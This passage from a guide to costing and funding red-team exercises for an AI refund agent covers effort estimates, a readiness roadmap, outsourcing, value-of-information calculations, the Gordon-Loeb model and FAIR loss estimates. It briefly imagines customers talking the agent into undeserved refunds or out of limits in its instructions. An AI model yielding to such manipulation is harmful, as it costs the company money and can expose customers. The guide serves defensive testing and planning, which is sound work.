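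expected cost = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The company's engineers think isolating the network (A) will most likely take 35 person-days, but could take as few as 20 or as many as 80. The expected effort is (20 + 4 × 35 + 80) ÷ 6 = 40 person-days.

The result is higher than the most likely figure because the work can overrun that figure by up to 45 days but can come in at most 15 days under it. With the probability curve usually used with this formula, the most likely figure of 35 days would be enough only 37% of the time, and 40 days would be enough 54% of the time. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the company would need to set aside about 50 days.

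The shortfall can persist when a project adds up many estimates. The GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* gives the example of a programme to buy 32 drones. The most likely costs of the parts added up to $2.47 billion, but a simulation gave only about a 15% chance that this would be enough. Raising the chance to 80% required $2.79 billion. Most of the risk came from software, whose cost might exceed its own most likely estimate by almost half.

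People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. The GAO notes that expert opinion has been shown to cover only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes, so some estimators widen the limits experts give them. A range alone also doesn't show what might go wrong, so the engineers should write down the circumstances behind each figure. For example, A might take 20 days if the payment supplier offers a test account, 35 if the engineers have to build a copy of the payment system, and 80 if they must first separate the agent from other systems that share its login. A phone call to the supplier could then rule out part of the range before the company approves any funding.

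Uncertainty about the amount of work also makes the finish date uncertain. The six weeks planned for A assume 40 person-days of work. With the same engineers, A would use up its one week of float at about 47 person-days. Based on the probability curve, there is about a 26% chance that the work will take longer than that and delay the exercise, even though A isn't on the critical path.

The transcripts and grader check could be late too. Suppose C and D together have a 60% chance of finishing by the end of week 8. If delays in the two lines of work are independent, the chance that everything is ready by then is 0.74 × 0.60, or about 44%. The GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains this effect with two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. In February 2011, the schedule for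 a US Coast Guard ship had 57 activities leading directly into one delivery milestone, yet a review two months earlier had identified only one risk.

The company should therefore present week 8 as the earliest start and avoid booking outside testers for the following Monday unless it can change the date cheaply.

### The company's costs

In the invented company's estimates below, the figures for the gaps are expected costs, calculated in the same way as the figure for A.

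| Item | Person-days | One-off or yearly |
|---|---|---|
| A: isolated network | 40 | One-off, with checks after each change to the agent's tools |
| B: written authority and stop rule | 5 | One-off, with a new approval for each exercise |
| C: full transcripts | 20 | One-off, with a small bill for storage |
| D: violation definitions and grader check | 15 | One-off, with a new check if the grader changes |
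| E: repair reserve | 60 | Yearly |
| F: training for more testers | 25 | One-off for each group of testers |
| G: automated attack tool | 30 | One-off, with updates as new attacks appear |
| H: psychological support | 10 | Yearly |
| Full exercise | 100 | Yearly |

Closing all eight gaps takes 205 person-days. The five tier 1 gaps take 140, the two in tier 2 take 55, and H, the only one in tier 3, takes 10. The exercise adds 100, bringing the first-year total to 305, so a manager who is told only the exercise figure sees about a third of the work.

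Assuming one exercise a year, 135 of the 305 days are one-off work and 170 recur every year. A company can easily approve the one-off work and then treat the job as finished, but gap E will reopen if next year's budget contains nothing for repairs. The one-off items also need the upkeep listed in the table.

The company should count all 60 days of the repair reserve when it plans its engineers' time, even though the repairs may take only 20.

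The exercise itself takes fewer days than Ofcom's 143, which is plausible because it covers one kind of failure and the budget lists the network, transcripts and grader separately. But the total for an agent can easily be higher than for a chatbot. The company spends 40 days on isolation alone, almost as many as Ofcom's fictional team spends on everything before its first attack.

Person-days also show what other work the company gives up. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, it gave up whatever they would otherwise have built. For the refund company, 305 days is well over a year of one engineer's time, so the roadmap should list the work that will be delayed.

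### One row of the roadmap

A roadmap puts all of this into one line for each gap. The invented company's entry for gap A might look like this:

| Gap | Tier | Owner | Dependency | Cost range | Date | Proof of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent could reach the live payment system | 1 | The lead platform engineer, by name | B must come first | 20 to 80 person-days, expected 40 | End of week 7, and no later than week 8 | A colleague tries to pay a refund from the test environment, and none appears in the live system's records |

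The description includes the harm, as every tier 1 entry must. A task called "Improve network security" would be almost impossible to finish. The cost entry gives the full range, because an approver who sees only the 40 may blame a bill for 55 on poor management, even though the engineers had always considered it possible.

The target for finishing the work is the end of week 7. If the work slips past week 8, the exercise starts late, so the owner should warn the person who approves the exercise as soon as that looks likely. A colleague carries out the final check, as with any other repair.

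Updating the row can change other rows. If the payment supplier confirms in week 2 that it has no test account, the 20-day figure is no longer possible and the expected cost goes up. The company then has to recalculate the critical path, which may now run through A.

### Building a team or buying tests

The company could pay outsiders to attack its agent instead of training testers and building a tool. This would replace the work on F and G and much of the exercise, but very little of the rest. Outside testers would still need written permission and a contained environment, and the company would still have to define an undeserved refund, keep the transcripts and repair what the testers find. A supplier might help with the grader or bring its own test environment, but the company would have to check both. Even if the company signed a contract immediately, it would be about eight weeks away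 from a safe test.

For a rough comparison, suppose a supplier charges $80,000 per exercise and the company's staff spend 20 days helping. At $600 per staff day, that is equivalent to about 153 person-days. The first in-house exercise takes 155 days: 100 for the exercise, 25 for training and 30 for the tool. The two options therefore cost almost the same in the first year. In later years, an in-house exercise takes about 100 days plus upkeep, so it is cheaper if the company tests regularly and its trained staff stay. If the company expects to run only one exercise, the choice depends more on the quality of the testers than on the price.

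Frequent changes to the system are a reason to have some red-teaming ability in-house. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* points out that developers constantly change prompts, models and permissions, and that any change can create a new weakness. A yearly external test would miss it. Adversa sells red teaming for agents and benefits if customers want continuous tests, but the argument is sound for a company that changes its agent every week. A company that updates its agent twice a year has less need for a testing subscription.

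Outsiders are most useful when they know something the company doesn't. Ofcom recommends them for specialised or high-risk harms, such as terrorism, and for small developers without their own experts. They can also be more independent. The refund company mostly worries about fraud, and its customer-support staff may know more about dishonest refund claims than an AI security firm. It might therefore hire outsiders who know how to attack language models and rely on its own staff for knowledge of fraud.

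Buyers should also check whether a product attacks their AI system or only filters what goes in and out of it. In SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, Matt Honea, head of security at the healthcare company Hippocratic AI, compares free tools with paid platforms and expects the paid ones to make better decisions because they take more context into account. But several of the products he lists check inputs and outputs while a system is running. Such a filter may protect an agent, but the company still has to attack the agent with the filter on to find out how well it works. Honea's column also isn't entirely disinterested, since one of the two new attacks it presents comes from Hippocratic AI.

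Some suppliers sell both the test and the remedy. Forbes BiH reports that Gray Swan uses data from its public contests to train Shade, an automated attacker, and also sells Cygnal, which monitors a model and blocks harmful answers. The data may improve both products, but a customer with alarming test results is also a likely buyer of Cygnal. To protect itself, the refund company can have its own staff check the serious findings against its definition of a violation. The contract should also state whether the supplier may reuse attacks that worked on the company's agent.

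Even organisations with strong in-house teams use outsiders. Mindgard (2026), another seller of AI red teaming, reports that Microsoft began funding 18 university labs across six continents in July 2026. The refund company could hire an experienced outsider for its first exercise and have its one trained tester and a colleague work alongside them. Afterwards, the two employees could rerun the known attacks whenever the agent changes, and outsiders could return about once a year to look for new ones.

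## Deciding what to fund

A costed roadmap doesn't show whether the exercise is worth paying for. Testing an AI system gives the company information but doesn't itself make the system safer. That information has financial value only if it could change what the company does, for example by leading it to delay a launch.

### What a test is worth

In this invented example, a firm is about to release an AI agent and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cost the firm £2m. Delaying the release to repair the agent would cost £400,000, whether or not the flaw exists.

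Without a test, releasing the agent has an expected cost of £600,000 (30% of £2m). Delaying costs £400,000, so the firm should delay.

Now suppose a test catches the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The firm delays the release if the test finds the flaw, and otherwise releases the agent.

| What happens | Chance | Cost | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test finds the flaw, and the firm delays and repairs | 24% | £400,000 | £96,000 |
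| The test misses the flaw, and the firm releases the agent | 6% | £2m | £120,000 |
| There is no flaw, and the firm releases the agent | 70% | £0 | £0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **£216,000** |

The test reduces the expected cost from £400,000 to £216,000, so the firm should pay up to £184,000 for it. If the test gave false alarms for 10% of sound agents, unnecessary delays would add £28,000 to the expected cost and reduce the test's value to £156,000.

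With a perfect test, the firm would pay only for necessary repairs, which cost £120,000, so the test would be worth £280,000. *The Value of Information*, a chapter from a primer on decision trees, points out that no real test can be worth more than a perfect one. The firm can therefore reject a quote of £300,000 without studying the supplier's methods. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the same upper limit to trials of AI systems, then separately estimates how much an organisation could learn from a particular trial.

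The refund company's preparation and attacks take 180 person-days, or £90,000 at an invented rate of £500 a day. The test in the example is worth buying at that price. The comparison leaves out the repair reserve because the £400,000 figure already includes repairs.

### When a test is worth nothing

The test has no value if the firm would ignore the result. If the sales department has promised customers a launch date and the firm will release the agent regardless, testing only adds the price of the test to the expected cost of £600,000.

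Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that an evaluation only adds to a firm's costs if the firm can't adjust its repairs to the findings, whether because it has no engineers free or because it has fixed the repair schedule in advance. A budget holder therefore can't judge the testing budget separately from the repair budget. The US Defense Department's unrepaired red-team findings show what can happen when an organisation finds problems faster than it repairs them.

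Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings over five months in 2026, in roughly fortnightly batches, but the firm released only three changes to the live agent's behaviour in that time. Zhang and Esposito suggest spending extra money on repairs if findings are waiting for engineers, and on testing if engineers deal with each finding as it arrives.

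A test also loses value with age. The interviewing agent's reliability changed even when there was no new release. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest difference observed between consecutive releases. That estimate is imprecise and comes from one agent, but a company should be wary of using a March test to approve a June launch.

Even a firm that acts on results can waste money on a weak test. In the example, releasing the agent is cheaper than delaying only if the chance of a flaw is below 20% (£400,000 ÷ £2m). A clean result from the 80% test lowers the chance from 30% to about 8%, so the firm can release. A clean result from a test that catches only 40% of flaws lowers it to just over 20%, so the firm should delay whatever the result and gains nothing by paying for the test. Similarly, *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information*,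 a set of teaching slides, advises doctors against a test if no result would change the treatment.

A good test can also be pointless if the firm is already fairly sure there is a flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 60% before testing, a clean result from the 80% test still leaves a 23% chance, so the firm should skip the test and start the repairs.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Budget holders may also have heard a general rule that security spending shouldn't exceed about 37% of the expected loss. ActiveCyber (2026) calls the model behind it a widely applied benchmark.

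The model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, from one threat. *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, and *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which gives

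net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

A firm should keep spending on security until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates this with a company that has a 20% chance of a breach that would lose it $100m. The first $1m of spending halves that chance, which cuts the expected loss by $10m. The fourth $1m cuts it by only $1m, so the company stops at $4m.

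The model makes several assumptions:

- Each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before.
- Spending helps from the first dollar, with no fixed cost to pay first.
- No amount of spending removes the risk completely.
- The loss isn't catastrophic, and the firm cares only about averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1m like a certain loss of $10,000.

For two families of formulas for *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. It is often much lower.

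For example, suppose *L* is $400,000 and *v* is 50%, so the expected loss is $200,000. One of their formulas, with their illustrative settings, is *S* = *v* ÷ (1 + *z*/100,000). The best amount to spend is then about $41,400, or 21% of the expected loss. That lowers the expected loss to about $141,400, and the total cost, including the spending, to about $182,800. Spending $100,000 would halve the expected loss, but the total cost would be $200,000, the same as spending nothing.

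The 37% limit does not hold for every formula that fits Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs formulas within the model for which the best amount to invest is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical smoothness condition brings it close to 100%. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart further from the original assumptions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, other mathematicians have since extended the 37% result from two examples to a large class of formulas.

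The 37% limit fails most obviously when a protective measure can't be bought in part. If a $190,000 measure would eliminate an expected loss of $200,000, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 95% of the loss. The firm with the flawed agent is in a similar position. Without a test, its best choice is to spend £400,000 to avoid an expected loss of £600,000, or 67% of the loss. The limit would allow only about £221,000, which is not enough to delay and repair the agent.

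Attackers who respond to a firm's defences are another problem for the rule. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models such an attacker and finds that a firm may rationally spend as much as the whole potential loss. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* accounts for protection that lasts for years, which also raises the efficient level of spending.

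For an exercise, asking what the next dollar would achieve is more useful than applying the 37% limit. This works for spending that the company can vary gradually, such as on the number of attack attempts, but not for an isolated network, because a partly built one may protect nothing.

### Estimating losses with FAIR

These calculations all need an estimate of expected loss. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is one method of producing it, which The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes as a standard. The group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the probable frequency and size of future losses, and breaks each into parts that are easier to estimate.

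Suppose the refund agent will handle 2 million chats a year, and customers try to get an undeserved refund in 1% of them. If 5% of those 20,000 attempts succeed, the company pays 1,000 undeserved refunds. Each costs an average of £80 for the refund and £20 in staff time, so the expected loss is £100,000 a year. These figures are invented too.

A red-team exercise can improve the estimate of the 5%, but not of the 1%, which depends on how many customers are dishonest.

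FAIR sorts losses into six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and legal judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. The standard counts fraud losses as replacement costs, so the £80 is a replacement cost and the £20 is a response cost. The list helps people remember less obvious costs, such as a regulator's fine or customers who leave.

Like the roadmap, FAIR uses three-point estimates. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* aims for ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. To check a range, the estimator imagines choosing between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the true value falls within the range, and the other pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An estimator who prefers the wheel isn't 90% sure and should widen the range. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer then picks a value from each range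 thousands of times to show how likely losses of different sizes are.

The AI version, FAIR-AIR, appears in the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. Users start from five sources of AI risk, such as employees using chatbots without permission. They describe specific scenarios, estimate the losses, identify what drives those losses, and compare ways to reduce them. The playbook's sample result is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information to a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5m, which gives an expected loss of $250,000. The sample leaves out ranges, which are one of FAIR's main strengths. A budget holder would want to know whether $5m means $4m to $6m or $500,000 to $50m.

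The FAIR Institute's playbook *Navigating the New Frontier* applies the method to AI agents from outside suppliers. If a customer-service bot goes offline, for instance, the company has to pay people to do the bot's work, may lose sales, and may need engineers to replace the model. The playbook's author works for Safe Security, which sells risk software, so companies should judge the method on its logic rather than its promoters' enthusiasm.

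### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody can look up the chance that a new agent has a serious flaw. Martin Stanley of NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cybersecurity's fixed measurements don't suit AI systems, whose answers to similar questions vary. The FAIR Institute replies that its method gives results as ranges, so it can allow for this variation.

Questioning experts in a structured way can make the guesses more rigorous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a Delphi study, which collects and refines expert estimates over several rounds, with nine cybersecurity experts. The researchers combined the experts' ranges in a simulation of how AI might increase the damage from cyberattacks. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the nine experts could all make the same mistake.

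A funding decision often requires only the *break-even value*, at which the company would be indifferent between two choices. If the test in the example costs £90,000, it pays for itself as long as the chance of a flaw is between about 7% and 43%. A security manager who thinks the chance is 35% and a product manager who thinks it is 10% can both support the test. The Open Group similarly says that more precision is useful only if it could change the decision.

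Break-even values are less helpful when several inputs are uncertain. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the £90,000 test is worth buying only if the loss would be between about £775,000 and £3.6m. Below that range, the firm should release the agent without a test. Above it, the firm should delay even if a test found nothing, because the test misses one flaw in five. Managers who can't agree whether the loss would be £500,000 or £5m can't settle the argument with this calculation, but they can see from it that they need to investigate the size of the loss.

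### Rare, large losses

The estimate of £100,000 a year assumes that dishonest customers act separately. But somebody might post a trick online that works every time, and 50,000 people might use it before the company notices. At £100 each, that would cost £5m. If the chance of this is 4% a year, the expected loss is £200,000, twice the loss from ordinary fraud. The expected loss would be £50,000 if the chance is 1%, and £500,000 if it is 10%.

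An organisation can't tell from experience which figure is right, because an event with a 4% chance of happening each year has about a 66% chance of not happening in ten years. Attacks may also come in bursts, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original Gordon-Loeb model to account for them.

A FAIR simulation estimates the chance of a very large loss as well as the average loss. The Open Group expects most losses to be small, with a remote chance of a huge one, and recommends estimating the whole range. It also warns against looking only at the worst case, since almost anything is possible. But a simulation can't include a disaster that nobody thought of. The average is also of little use to a company if a £5m loss would bankrupt it, and the Gordon-Loeb model excludes losses of that kind.

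Limiting a large loss is often easier than estimating its probability. If the payment system requires a person to approve any refunds by the agent beyond £50,000 in a day, the trick can cost at most £50,000 before somebody has to look. Whether the chance is 1% or 10% then matters much less. The limit needs testing, and it has to be in the payment system because a customer might talk the agent out of a limit in its instructions.

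### Harm to other people

Suppose the agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The customer could be badly hurt, while the company might pay only to handle a complaint. FAIR measures losses from the company's point of view, so harm to the customer counts only if someone, such as the customer or a regulator, reacts in a way that costs the company money.

A company can therefore make a rational choice that is bad for everybody else. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, argues that this can lead firms to spend too little on security. Jardine, Leverett and Geer argue in *Hezah! Ransomware* that it depends on the attack. In their view, a data breach mostly hurts people outside the firm, so suffering one should give the firm little reason to invest more.

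*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* argues that harm to outsiders isn't enough to prove that a market has failed, and that clumsy regulation could do more harm than good. This argument is about government policy, so a company deciding about its own agent still has to consider whom the agent might hurt.

Counting harm to outsiders can change the value of a test. In the example, a firm that always delays never releases the flaw, while a firm that relies on the test releases it 6% of the time. The test saves money by avoiding unnecessary delays, but customers bear part of the extra risk. If the flaw would cost customers £3m on top of the firm's £2m, the expected cost with the test rises to £396,000, compared with £400,000 for delaying without a test. The test is then worth only £4,000, and the firm should delay without it.

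Laws can make the company pay for some of this harm through fines and compensation. But victims may never learn that the agent was responsible, and a fine may be smaller than the damage.

The company must meet fixed minimum standards whatever the calculation recommends. One such standard is the tier 1 rule that the refund agent can't reach live payments during the exercise. Srivastava treats some controls as mandatory and lets some risks veto a proposal, so no expected profit can make up for a failed safety check. Fixed standards protect outsiders only from the dangers somebody listed. A company can also meet a standard only on paper, and a standard doesn't show how much more to spend once the company has met it.

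### Why part of the money may buy nothing

The refund company has 220 person-days available, about 92% of the 240 that a full exercise needs. Closing gaps A to D takes 80 days, running the exercise takes 100, and repairs take 60.

But the exercise can't start until the company meets every readiness criterion. If the company saves 20 days by leaving out full transcripts (gap C) or half of the work on the isolated network (gap A), it won't be ready to start, even if it allocates the other 220 days.

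Two other cuts are easier to defend. The company could shorten the attacks from 100 days to 80 and make a weaker claim about how often the agent fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes this trade-off between testing effort and precision. Or the company could cut the repair reserve to 40 days and promise in writing to delay the launch until engineers have finished the repairs. Either plan fits the budget exactly, but the 40 days for the network are only the expected time, and the chance of an overrun is nearly even. An overrun would take more days from the attacks or the repairs, after the company had done most of the preparation.

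A text-only exercise, with the agent's tools disconnected, is a safer use of the 220 days. It needs 170 days, with 40 for gaps B to D, 70 for running the exercise and 60 for repairs. Spending the remaining 50 days on the isolated network gives the company about an 80% chance of finishing it for a later full exercise.

The text-only exercise still covers only what the agent promises, not what it pays. Under Srivastava's rule, evidence about a system with less authority never counts as evidence that the system is safe with more. A good result could therefore support launching an agent that recommends refunds for staff to approve, but not one that pays refunds itself.

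A small launch can also be misleading. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 1% of a refund system's actions are unsafe and each unsafe action costs $200. At 300 cases a day, the yearly loss is $219,000, which is below the company's limit of $300,000 even with no checks. At 1,644 cases a day, the company would have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions to stay within the limit, but its reviewers can stop only 31%.

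Splitting the work also takes more days in total. After the text-only exercise and the network, a full exercise would still need 160 days for attacks and repairs, plus some upkeep. Together, the two exercises are expected to take about 370 days, compared with 240 for a full exercise now. The extra 130 days make sense only if the company would use the text-only result, for instance to launch the version in which staff approve refunds. Otherwise, it should use the days to prepare for a full exercise next year. Before choosing either plan, the head of the red team should ask for the missing 20 days, and preferably 30 in case the network takes longer than expected.

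### The one-page request

The budget holder probably won't read the roadmap, the tiers and the loss estimates. A one-page request is enough if it starts with the decision they have to make. The invented company's request might begin: "Please approve 220 person-days for a text-only exercise and an isolated network. The agent will not pay refunds until it has passed a full exercise."

The options come next.

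| Option | Person-days | What the company could decide afterwards | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exercise now | 240, or 20 more than the budget | Whether the agent may pay refunds | Kinds of attack that the one trained tester doesn't know, and very rare failures |
| Text-only exercise now, with a network for a full exercise later | 220 now, and about 160 next year | Whether the agent may recommend refunds for staff to approve | Whether customers can get the agent to pay, as well as unfamiliar attacks and very rare failures |
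| No exercise | 0 | Nothing new, so the agent stays switched off | Both what the agent promises and what it pays |

The page should include the option of doing nothing because, although it uses no person-days, the company would keep paying staff to handle every refund. If managers would launch the agent untested, the third row should include that and the estimated loss.

Below the table, the request should explain why the company prefers one option and which assumption matters most. For the text-only exercise, the most important assumption is that the company would launch an agent whose refunds need approval. The request should also state what the company would do in response to each result. For example, if testers obtain an undeserved promise in more than 1% of attempts, the company would delay the launch until it had repaired and retested the agent. If the budget holder won't agree to these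 responses beforehand, the exercise may not be worth its cost.

The last line of the page names the person who accepts the remaining risk. That person should be the executive who can delay the launch, since the head of the red team can describe the risk but has no power over the release. The executive signs for specific risks, such as the agent making promises the company has to honour, and the signature expires when the agent gains a new tool or on a fixed date. An executive can accept the risk of losing the company's money, but can't consent on behalf of customers whose addresses the agent might reveal. For that risk, the page should state the minimum standard the agent must meet before launch and name the person who will check it.
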